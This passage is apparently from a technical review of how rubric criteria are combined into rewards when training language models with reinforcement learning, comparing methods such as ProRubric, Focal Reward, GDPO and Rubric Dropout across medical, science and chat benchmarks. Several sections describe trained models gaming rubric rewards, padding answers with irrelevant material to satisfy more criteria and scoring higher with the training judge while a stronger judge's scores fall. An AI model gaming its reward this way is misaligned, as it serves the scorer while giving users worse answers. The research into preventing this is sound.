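Length alone does not explain the difference between the rewards. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness. ProRubric's answers were longer than these shortened answers and still scored almost ten points higher. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length could have caused part of the original fall.

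A strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness but prevented most of the gain in coverage. At $\beta=0.04$, the model trained on the sum reached 49.3 on appropriateness and only 28.4 on coverage. A weaker penalty worked well with grouping. At $\beta=0.01$, ProRubric reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the model trained on the sum reached 27.9 and 27.7. This was the best compromise among the KL settings, although the researchers decided to emphasise intermediate settings only after seeing the results.

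Supervised fine-tuning did even better in medicine. The researchers fine-tuned the model on example answers released with the training rubrics, each the highest-scoring of six under its rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the standard HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's (35.1 against 34.7). So using a rubric to choose examples did not cause the harm that reinforcement learning on the sum did. However, the fine-tuned model's scores fell on two multiple-choice tests, from 65.2% to 59.5% on MedQA and from 41.1% to 36.0% on GPQA-Diamond.

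The researchers conclude that aggregation was the main problem, but one of their experiments suggests that the rubric was also missing a criterion. They added one to every list, requiring answers to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the ordinary sum, almost as much as it had risen with grouping. It rose from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. Coverage did not fall in either case.

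The new criterion had as much weight as an average ProRubric group, so with four groups it would make up a fifth of the total reward. It also covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so the researchers don't count it as part of their method. Still, the result supports an explanation they cite from Mahmoud and colleagues, who saw a similar reversal and attributed it to rubrics that omit important ways an answer can fail. Incomplete criteria and a poor way of combining them can both do harm, and fixing both helped more than fixing either alone.

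### Judges disagree about what is worse

Language models, not clinicians, scored all these answers. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians' verdicts on HealthBench almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a measure where higher is better). Its agreement with physicians was weaker on criteria about complex responses (0.45, against 0.57 between physicians). DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's groups, but using groups written by another model changed appropriateness scores by less than two points.

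The size of the fall depends heavily on the judge. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro but only 8.2 with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the judge used in training. A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave every model lower scores but ranked them in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. By its scores, appropriateness fell from 33.7 to 14.4 with the sum and to 20.3 with ProRubric.

The researchers repeated the comparison in science, dialogue and writing, with a separate policy for each domain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 200 answers per domain on four general criteria: dealing with the main request first, adapting to the user's situation, including only useful material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. Two judges also compared whole answers without a rubric. The last two columns below show how often each judge preferred the untrained model to the one trained on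 the sum, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

| Domain | Untrained score | Change with sum | Change with ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% | 1% |

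DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the tuned model's science answers lower on the four criteria but almost always chose them in direct comparisons. They were more complete but contained more unnecessary material. Completeness can outweigh this fault in a direct comparison, but under the four criteria, unnecessary material affects a fixed quarter of the score. Whether training made the science answers worse therefore depends on how the evaluator weighs their qualities.

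The judges' results also differ for ProRubric in medicine. GPT-5.6-luna picked the untrained model over ProRubric's model in 80% of decided comparisons, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the untrained model in 33%.

The same kind of reward had very different effects across domains. The gap between the best and worst domains was 13 points before tuning, 34 after training on summed rubrics, and 29 after training with ProRubric. These gaps compare separate policies, so they do not measure unevenness in one model, but they suggest that a developer who uses summed rubrics everywhere could get good results in writing and poor ones in medicine.

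The rubrics may explain part of the pattern. Many medical criteria only require an answer to mention something, so naming an item often earns points. The scientific criteria usually require an actual derivation, and in 195 of 300 cases naming an item left the reward unchanged. However, the writing rubric also rewarded unrequested material, and writing improved, which the researchers don't explain. They also note that the science rubrics were much shorter than the others and included negative weights, so the effects of subject and rubric are hard to separate.

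The evidence that aggregation alone causes the fall is weaker in science. Grouping the original criteria or rating them together recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten groups.

### Moving weight to unmet criteria

Another way to limit compensation is to reduce the weight of criteria that the policy already meets, as *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does during training. For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers. A judge compares them in pairs and scores each answer from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The usual weighted sum of these scores determines which answer wins each comparison and by how much, and these results give answer $i$ a provisional reward $R_i$.

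The method next estimates how well the better answers already meet criterion $k$:

$$P_k=\sum_i r_i\,\frac{\bar s_{i,k}}{10},\qquad r_i=\frac{e^{R_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/T}}.$$

Here $\bar s_{i,k}$ is answer $i$'s average score on the criterion, and $r_i$ gives more influence to answers with a higher provisional reward. The setting $T$ controls how much more. If $P_k$ is close to 1, the good answers have little left to gain on that criterion. The new weight is proportional to

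$$w_k\,(1-P_k+\epsilon)^\gamma,$$

where $w_k$ is the original weight, $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $\gamma$, set to 2, controls how strongly weight moves. The program rescales the weights to keep their total the same and recalculates the rewards from the same scores, so the judge has no extra work.

In the chest-pain example, suppose $P_k$ is 0.2 for the decisive criterion and 0.9 for each of the others. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the factors are $0.8^2=0.64$ and $0.1^2=0.01$, so the decisive criterion counts 64 times as much as each of the others. Answer A's weighted score becomes 0.93 and answer B's becomes 0.12. However, raising the decisive criterion's weight has no effect if all eight answers miss it.

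Huang and colleagues describe a prompt that asked the model to play a man called Tong Chi Ming. The criterion of writing in the first person started with 37.5% of the weight, and their method raised this to 78.2%. The policy trained with fixed weights described the man in the third person, while the policy trained with their method spoke as him.

The method gives more weight to criteria on which answers score badly, whether or not those criteria are important. If a judge wrongly fails every good answer on some minor point, that point will gain weight. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can amplify errors in the rubric or judge. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related method with some protection against this. That method groups criteria by role and severity, because failures on any single criterion are too rare to measure reliably, and uses a separate grading pass to check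 which groups the policy keeps failing.

### Better on hard criteria

Huang and colleagues sorted criteria by the untrained model's scores, with those below 5 counting as hard and those above 8.5 as easy. On general prompts, the average scores out of 10 were:

| Model | Hard, untrained | Hard, fixed weights | Hard, Focal Reward | Easy, fixed weights | Easy, Focal Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
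| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.24 | 5.24 | 5.71 | 9.51 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.87 | 4.82 | 5.18 | 9.45 | 9.44 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.74 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 9.46 | 9.45 |

Focal Reward improved performance on the hard criteria and left performance on the easy ones almost unchanged. Results on science prompts were similar. Across both sets of prompts, the share of answers that passed the hard criteria was 5 to 10 percentage points higher than with fixed weights. The answers were also 17% to 32% shorter.

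However, tuning with fixed weights already achieved most of this narrowing. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference between easy and hard criteria was 6.1 points before tuning, 4.3 with fixed weights and 3.8 with Focal Reward. Some of the first reduction may be an artefact, since criteria chosen for their low scores tend to score higher when measured again. This should affect both rewards equally, so the further half-point reduction with Focal Reward is better evidence of a real effect.

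These results show more even performance across criteria, but it would become more even across prompts only if the hard criteria were concentrated on the prompts where the model does worst.

On average over six benchmarks, Focal Reward also beat the other methods:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.82 | 49.98 | 54.42 |
| Veto (a gate on hard rules) | 40.19 | 53.70 | 61.38 |
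| Minimum score | 40.59 | 53.96 | 61.30 |
| Fixed equal weights | 43.49 | 58.01 | 65.47 |
| Fixed weights from GPT-4o | 43.25 | 58.64 | 66.36 |
| Focal Reward, from equal weights | 45.68 | 60.02 | 67.91 |
| Focal Reward, from GPT-4o's weights | 45.25 | 59.96 | 68.86 |

Huang and colleagues tested two versions of their method, one starting from GPT-4o's weights and the other from equal weights. They report that at least one version beat the best of the other methods in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, and that both did in 17. The exception was Qwen3-8B on Arena-Hard, where the version starting from GPT-4o's weights scored 60.47, the best alternative scored 60.23, and the equal-weights version scored 59.83.

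Updating the weights during training seems essential. On the four general benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 48.6 with Focal Reward but only 46.0 when the weights stayed fixed after the first adjustment, about the same as with equal weights. The researchers did not repeat every training run with new random seeds, so differences of one or two points on a single benchmark could be due to chance.

### Why did gates help in one study and hurt in others?

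The veto and minimum-score rules are meant to stop good scores on easy criteria from hiding a serious failure. But in the Focal Reward experiments, for all three models, both rules did worse on average than a plain sum. This seems to conflict with the medical study, where grouping helped.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, also got worse results with a gate than with a sum. They studied criteria that depend on each other. For example, an answer should get little credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. Their hard gate counted a dependent criterion only if the answer met the one it depended on. Across three benchmarks and three training runs, the gate averaged 64.0 against 66.4 for the sum with Qwen2.5-7B, and 64.1 against 66.6 with Llama-3.1-8B.

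The studies conflict partly because they use different measures. In the medical study, grouping the original criteria raised appropriateness by 8.9 points but coverage by only 1.7. The other two studies report standard HealthBench scores, which are closer to coverage, so they could have missed most of such a benefit. But the difference in measures could explain only a small gain, not the loss of 0.1 to 2.8 HealthBench points that the gates and minimum-score rule caused compared with an equally weighted or plain sum.

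How well these methods work also depends on the task. With Qwen2.5-7B, the minimum-score rule scored 0.1 points below equal weights on HealthBench but 10.9 points below on Arena-Hard, where the model did worse than before tuning. Medical questions often have one requirement that an answer must meet, but many ordinary requests may not. ProRubric had a similar weakness on ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of scientific literature. The 4B model scored 61.1 there with ProRubric and 62.9 with the sum.

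How much of the reward a failure removes may matter more. In ProRubric, a failure removes only the reward for one group of criteria, so the policy can still learn from the other groups. A gate on the whole answer removes all of the reward. If the policy rarely meets the decisive criterion, every sampled answer scores zero for most prompts, and GRPO then gives the policy nothing to learn from those answers, even about criteria that some of them met.

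Ties are not always so harmful. When ProRubric had only one group, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets, yet appropriateness was as high as with several groups, and coverage was only 1.5 points lower. In that version, the judge gave one verdict on a rewritten summary of the rubric, which is probably easier to satisfy than 30 separate criteria at once.

Other designs limit a gate's effects in different ways. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on AI agent safety, gives a penalty score to one aspect of an answer when the answer breaks a strict rule, then adds up the scores for all the aspects. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a gate on the whole answer for questions about images. The reward is zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. The full method beat a checker by 0.8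 to 1.7 points on average over 15 benchmarks, but it also changed the criteria and scoring, so this comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

Errors by the judge make strict rules riskier. Suppose an answer meets all five criteria in a group, and the judge independently recognises each with 95% probability. Adding up the criteria gives the answer 95% of the group's credit on average, but a rule that requires five separate passes rejects it 23% of the time. Lv and colleagues say that hard gates are brittle for this reason. ProRubric partly avoids the problem by asking for one verdict per group.

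Lv and colleagues' own method, GEAR, replaces the hard gate with a gradual reduction. If criterion $i$ depends on criterion $j$ alone, its credit is

$$\hat q_i=p_i\,\big(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the judge's estimate that the answer meets criterion $i$, $\hat q_j$ is the corresponding estimate for criterion $j$, and $\lambda$ is the share of credit that remains if $j$ is unmet. Suppose an answer almost certainly explains what to do while waiting for an ambulance ($p_i=0.9$) but probably doesn't tell the reader to call one ($\hat q_j=0.3$). With $\lambda=0.2$, the explanation earns 0.40. It would earn 0.9 in a plain sum and nothing under a hard gate that treats the call as missing.

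GEAR averaged 72.6 with Qwen2.5-7B and 73.9 with Llama-3.1-8B, well above both the sum and the hard gate. In the medical study, partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. A strict gate therefore doesn't seem necessary to limit compensation, and on many tasks it may do more harm than the compensation it prevents.

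## Do the most heavily weighted qualities crowd out the rest?

A rubric can list dozens of criteria and still give a narrow reward if most of its weight falls on one or two qualities. Suppose eight of a rubric's ten equally weighted criteria cover what an answer should include, one covers conciseness and one covers safety. An answer that includes more of the required content will usually score higher, even if it rambles. Gates and extra weight can protect one decisive criterion, but in this example a whole quality, such as conciseness, may decline because too few criteria mention it.

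### Conciseness fell as the reward rose

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) looked for this problem by splitting the rubric score into parts. They tuned Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 6,400 chat prompts from RubricHub, a collection of prompts with rubrics. GPT-5.4 sorted every criterion into one of five qualities: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. Each prompt's rubric covered two to five of them.

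During training, the total rubric score kept rising while the communication style score stayed flat. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose at first and then fell.

The five scores are hard to interpret separately because the qualities overlap. An answer that follows instructions well is often well presented too, so its style score partly reflects instruction following. The researchers removed the overlap with a technique called Cholesky whitening. They put the qualities in order, predicted each score from the ones before it, and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores.

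For example, suppose scores for instruction following and style, both measured in standard deviations from the average, have a correlation of 0.6. An answer that scores 1 on instruction following should score about 0.6 on style. If it scores only 0.2, the remaining style score is −0.4. The method rescales this to −0.5 so that the remaining scores for every quality have the same spread.

After this adjustment, the scores for communication style and factual reliability clearly fell, but the answers may not have become worse written or less reliable. An adjusted score can fall just because a quality improved less than the others would predict. In the example, the answer's style is above average even though its adjusted score is negative. The adjusted scores also depend on the order of the qualities, because the first one in the list keeps everything it shares with the rest.

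The evidence on conciseness is more direct. Xia and colleagues read training samples and found that the model was listing irrelevant or redundant material to meet more criteria. They then isolated the conciseness criteria, which carried a third of the weight within communication style, and found that the unadjusted scores on these also fell steadily. Conciseness declined even though the reward included it, whereas the theory of omitted attributes concerns qualities that a reward leaves out.

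Rubrics for different prompts cover different qualities, so the qualities at risk also vary between prompts. If one prompt's rubric mentions conciseness and another's doesn't, only the first rewards brevity, yet training on either prompt updates the same parameters.

Qualities can also compete inside a reward model. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring this in *Hummer* by tuning copies of a reward model further on one quality each, then checking how much accuracy each copy loses on the others. They square the losses before averaging them, so one large loss counts more than several small ones.

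### Comparing answers on each quality separately

Xia and colleagues' first remedy is to compare the answers on each quality before combining the results. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. For each quality in the rubric, calculate the weighted share of its criteria that each answer meets.
2. Subtract the group's average for that quality and divide by the group's standard deviation.
3. Average the results for each answer, giving every quality in the rubric the same weight.
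4. Normalise these averages within the group to get the advantages.

Take four answers to one prompt, and suppose completeness has a weight of 0.8 and conciseness 0.2.

| Answer | Completeness | Conciseness | Weighted sum | Equal average of raw scores | Equal average after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.17 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.38 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.28 |
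| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | −0.17 |

The weighted sum ranks answer 1 highest, although it is not concise at all. Normalising puts answer 3 first because it is concise and only slightly below average on completeness.

An equal average of the raw scores also puts answer 3 first, but it ranks answer 4, the least complete, above answer 1. The conciseness scores vary more than the completeness scores (standard deviations of 0.50 and 0.28), so conciseness has nearly twice the influence. When Xia and colleagues trained a model with raw averages, it scored lower late in training than a model trained with the ordinary weighted sum (64.8 against 67.4 on Arena-Hard). Equal weights therefore seem to help only after the scores are normalised.

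### Better results in chat and science than in medicine

The researchers compared their remedy with the weighted sum and with dropping some criteria at random at each step. They trained separate models for chat, science and medicine. Each pair of scores below gives the best checkpoint's score, then the average over checkpoints from steps 400 to 600, the last third of training.

| Reward | Arena-Hard (chat) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | ResearchQA (science) | HealthBench (medicine) |
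|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 61.75 | 36.36 | 60.65 | 34.59 |
| Weighted sum | 70.79 / 67.41 | 43.94 / 40.71 | 79.97 / 79.56 | 55.21 / 53.76 |
| 30% of criteria dropped | 72.35 / 68.68 | 46.46 / 43.94 | 82.05 / 81.76 | 57.40 / 55.54 |
| 50% of criteria dropped | 72.70 / 69.54 | 47.47 / 44.95 | 81.80 / 81.41 | 57.38 / 55.33 |
| Qualities normalised, then averaged | 74.25 / 72.46 | 55.56 / 49.70 | 83.47 / 83.16 | 56.77 / 55.68 |

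Late in training, the remedy averaged 5 points higher on Arena-Hard than the weighted sum and 3 points higher than the better of the two dropping methods. The total rubric score rose about equally fast with the remedy and with the weighted sum, so the gain didn't come from slower training, and a developer watching only the total score would have missed it.

In medicine, the remedy's advantage over dropping criteria disappears. The two methods' late averages are almost equal, and the remedy's best checkpoint is slightly worse. Xia and colleagues point out that the medical rubrics already spread their weight more evenly across qualities, which left less imbalance to correct. This explanation is plausible, but the three domains also differ in other ways.

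The largest gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is the least certain. The test has only 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The researchers don't report repeated training runs for any of the methods.

The remedy also kept answers more concise, but they still grew longer during training. From step 400 onwards, the model trained with the remedy gave answers on Arena-Hard that were between 12% and 30% shorter than those of the model trained on the weighted sum. Between steps 400 and 600, though, average length grew by 37% with the remedy and 38% with the sum.

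As averages over prompts, these scores don't show whether the worst prompts improved most.

### Adding what the rubric omits

Balancing the qualities in a rubric can't restore one that the rubric never mentions. For this, Xia and colleagues add a general reward model, trained on human preferences, as one more quality. They place it last in the order and remove everything that the rubric's qualities can predict. What remains should reflect whatever people value in an answer that its rubric omits. They tested this only in chat, because suitable reward models for science and medicine are not readily available. The Arena-Hard results were:

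| Reward | Best checkpoint | Late average |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 70.79 | 67.41 |
| Reward model alone | 78.03 | 77.08 |
| Sum of the two | 79.00 | 78.12 |
| Rubric qualities and reward model, each normalised | 79.03 | 78.13 |
| The same, with overlap removed | 81.20 | 79.58 |

The reward model alone beat the rubric by almost 10 points in the late average, and combining the two did better than either alone. The reward model's lead is strong evidence against the idea that many written criteria are always better than one overall score. However, Arena-Hard compares whole answers with each other, which resembles the task reward models learn, so the test may favour them.

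Removing the overlap added about 1.5 points. But the method also removes overlap among the rubric's own qualities, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

The method could also magnify noise. Suppose the rubric explains 96% of the variance in the reward model's scores. The remaining 4% has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the method multiplies it by five to give it the same spread as the other qualities. If that remainder is mostly error, the error gets as much weight as instruction following.

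### Separate rewards in mathematics

The idea of normalising before averaging comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to separate rewards such as correctness and length. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had earlier normalised several objectives so that differences in scale would not unbalance them.

Liu and colleagues begin with a weakness in GRPO. Suppose two answers are each scored on two pass-or-fail tests, and one answer fails both. GRPO gives the pair the same advantages whether the other answer passes one test or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately before combining them, so the advantages are twice as large when the better answer passes both tests as when it passes one.

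GDPO still does not recover every lost distinction. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, where two pass only the first test and one passes only the second. Each answer's rewards total 1, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. Each reward varies within the group, but with equal weights the two sets of normalised scores cancel exactly, so GDPO gets no signal either.

In one experiment, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B was trained on math problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, and its correctness fell during those steps. The table shows how much accuracy on five math tests had changed by the end of training, in percentage points.

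| Test | Answers over the limit before training | Change with GRPO | Change with GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 35% | −0.7 | +1.9 |
| Minerva | 51% | +5.1 | +5.6 |
| AMC | 68% | +2.5 | +7.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 70% | +0.2 | +2.5 |
| AIME | 92% | −6.7 | −0.4 |

Here, one reward helped on some prompts and hurt on others. AIME has the hardest problems, and the untuned model nearly always used more than 4,000 tokens on them, so the length reward probably forced the largest change there. In this experiment, GDPO improved every result and made the effects of training more even, reducing the difference between the best and worst changes from 11.8 points to 7.4.

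The same pattern appeared on AIME with two larger models. GRPO lowered their accuracy by 5.2 and 9.1 points, and GDPO lowered it by 2.3 and 6.8. AIME has only 30 problems, although the researchers sampled 16 answers to each.

### Changing the criteria during training

Another way to stop a few criteria from dominating is to change which ones count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. They scored all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. A habit that satisfies one general criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, then earns a reward only when that criterion is kept.

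Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to other prompts every 20 steps. Its average scores over steps 400 to 600, in per cent, were:

| Model | Medicine, all criteria | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science, all criteria | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
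| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping criteria never lowered the late average in these runs, but the best share to drop varied. When the researchers dropped 60% for the 8B medical model, the score was half a point lower than with all criteria, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover every quality.

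For the 8B model, some neglected qualities improved the most. With half the criteria dropped, the pass rate on criteria about the patient's context rose from 31% to 44%, while the rate for communication barely changed. In science, the pass rate on criteria requiring a comparison rose from 42% to 56%. But when the 4B model trained with 30% of criteria dropped, its pass rate on context fell from 34% to 27%.

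Random dropping is less effective when several criteria repeat the same requirement. If three criteria ask for clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. So Yang and colleagues also grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This improved the late scores further in both domains and at every model size.

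They also tried POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. Its late score on the 8B medical test was 27.0, lower than with no remedy. They suspect that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria the model is already learning to exploit. *Focal Reward* did better by moving weight to criteria that good answers still fail, so results for one reweighting method don't necessarily apply to others.

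Developers can also train on one quality at a time. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sorted HealthBench criteria into accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality, and rewarded only one of these in each pass through the data. With the same number of updates, models trained this way scored higher than models trained on the weighted sum at all four sizes. Averaged over five random seeds, Qwen3-4B scored 0.716 instead of 0.690, and Qwen3-14B scored 0.788 instead of 0.762.

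Lan and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If the qualities are equally variable and not perfectly correlated, their weighted average varies less than any one of them. In a test with 16 answers per prompt, the total score had a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for single qualities. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a smaller spread does not by itself weaken the update. A simpler explanation may be that alternating between qualities gives each one a turn when no other can outweigh it.

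The order of the qualities also mattered. Before every pass, the researchers tried each quality on part of the data and continued with whichever gave the best overall score. When they used 30% of the data for these trials, the 4B model scored 0.746, compared with 0.712 for random orders. All five qualities still got three passes each, so the gain came from the order alone. This suggests that training on one quality could weaken another, because nothing in a pass devoted to communication directly protects accuracy. The main results are overall scores, so they don't show how much each quality rose or fell between passes.

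### Scores that fall late in training

Crowding out often gets worse as training continues. In Yang and colleagues' 8B medical run with all criteria, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Dropping half the criteria reduced that drop to 16.4 points.

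Experiments without rubrics show similar declines. In Liu and colleagues' run with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, correctness began to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO but kept improving with GDPO. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained a small model partly on its own confidence in its answers. The model's accuracy peaked early and drifted down when the rewards were added before normalising, but held its peak when they were normalised separately.

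But the size of the decline varies between experiments. Yang and colleagues and Xia and colleagues both trained Qwen3-4B for 600 steps on science prompts from RubricHub and tested it on ResearchQA. With ordinary rubric rewards, the score fell from a peak of 63.2 to an average of 41.6 late in training in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but only from 80.0 to 79.6 in Xia and colleagues'. The two teams used different training judges and graded the test differently, and either difference might explain the discrepancy.

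A developer can avoid some of the decline by saving checkpoints and choosing the best one. In Yang and colleagues' 8B medical runs, the best checkpoint scored 31.2 with all criteria and 31.5 with half of them dropped, so dropping criteria helped mainly when training continued too long. But the training judge could not detect the decline, so choosing the best checkpoint requires a different judge that can.

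These declines show instability within single runs. Few of the studies report repeated runs, but Liu and colleagues trained each model five times in an experiment on calling software tools. GDPO consistently reached higher rewards than GRPO for correctness and format, but the number of steps it needed to learn the format varied more from run to run.

### When equal weights are wrong

Giving all qualities the same weight assumes they are equally important. Suppose the quality weighted 0.8 in the four-answer example were safety and the other were style. Answer 1 would meet every safety criterion and answer 3 only half, but equal weights would still favour answer 3.

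The developer can still weight the two qualities unequally after normalising them. With the original weights of 0.8 and 0.2, answer 1 comes first again, as it does whenever safety has more than about 53% of the weight.

Equal averaging can also make safety's weight vary from prompt to prompt for no good reason. Safety gets half the weight in a rubric that covers only safety and style, but a fifth in one that covers all five qualities. Safety could therefore count for less on a dangerous medical question with a thorough rubric than on a harmless question with a short one.

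*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a case where normalising rewards separately went wrong. It logs four attempts at using several rewards together, none of which beat a simpler reward that put correctness first. It attributes this to the lesser rewards diluting the signal for correctness. But one attempt crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

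Qualities that the model has nearly mastered can also keep too much influence, because normalising enlarges whatever differences in score remain. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, therefore multiply each quality's weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the quality's average score as a share of the possible range and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the discount. On mathematical problems, this gave higher correctness than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons.

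Such a discount could compromise safety. If the average is 0.95 for safety and 0.50 for style, then with $\gamma=1$ and equal starting weights, style counts ten times as much. The safety failures in the remaining 5% may matter more than any improvement in style. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a nearly mastered quality stays that way.

Reducing the weight of a less important quality doesn't always work either. When Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers exceeded the length limit. The length reward was so much easier to earn that training still favored it. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untuned model's 55.4%, but the share of answers over the limit rose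 from 0.2% to 12.3%. Unlike a gate on the whole reward, this condition still rewards correct answers that are too long, so the model can learn from them.

*MetaRubric* sorts criteria into four levels of severity, from "nice-to-have" to things an answer must never do. It moves weight to groups of criteria that the model keeps failing, but limits each change so that a nice-to-have criterion can't outweigh a comparable must-have one. For an answer about chest pain, a developer could use these levels to give advice to call an ambulance more weight than any criterion about tone, however often the model gets the tone wrong.
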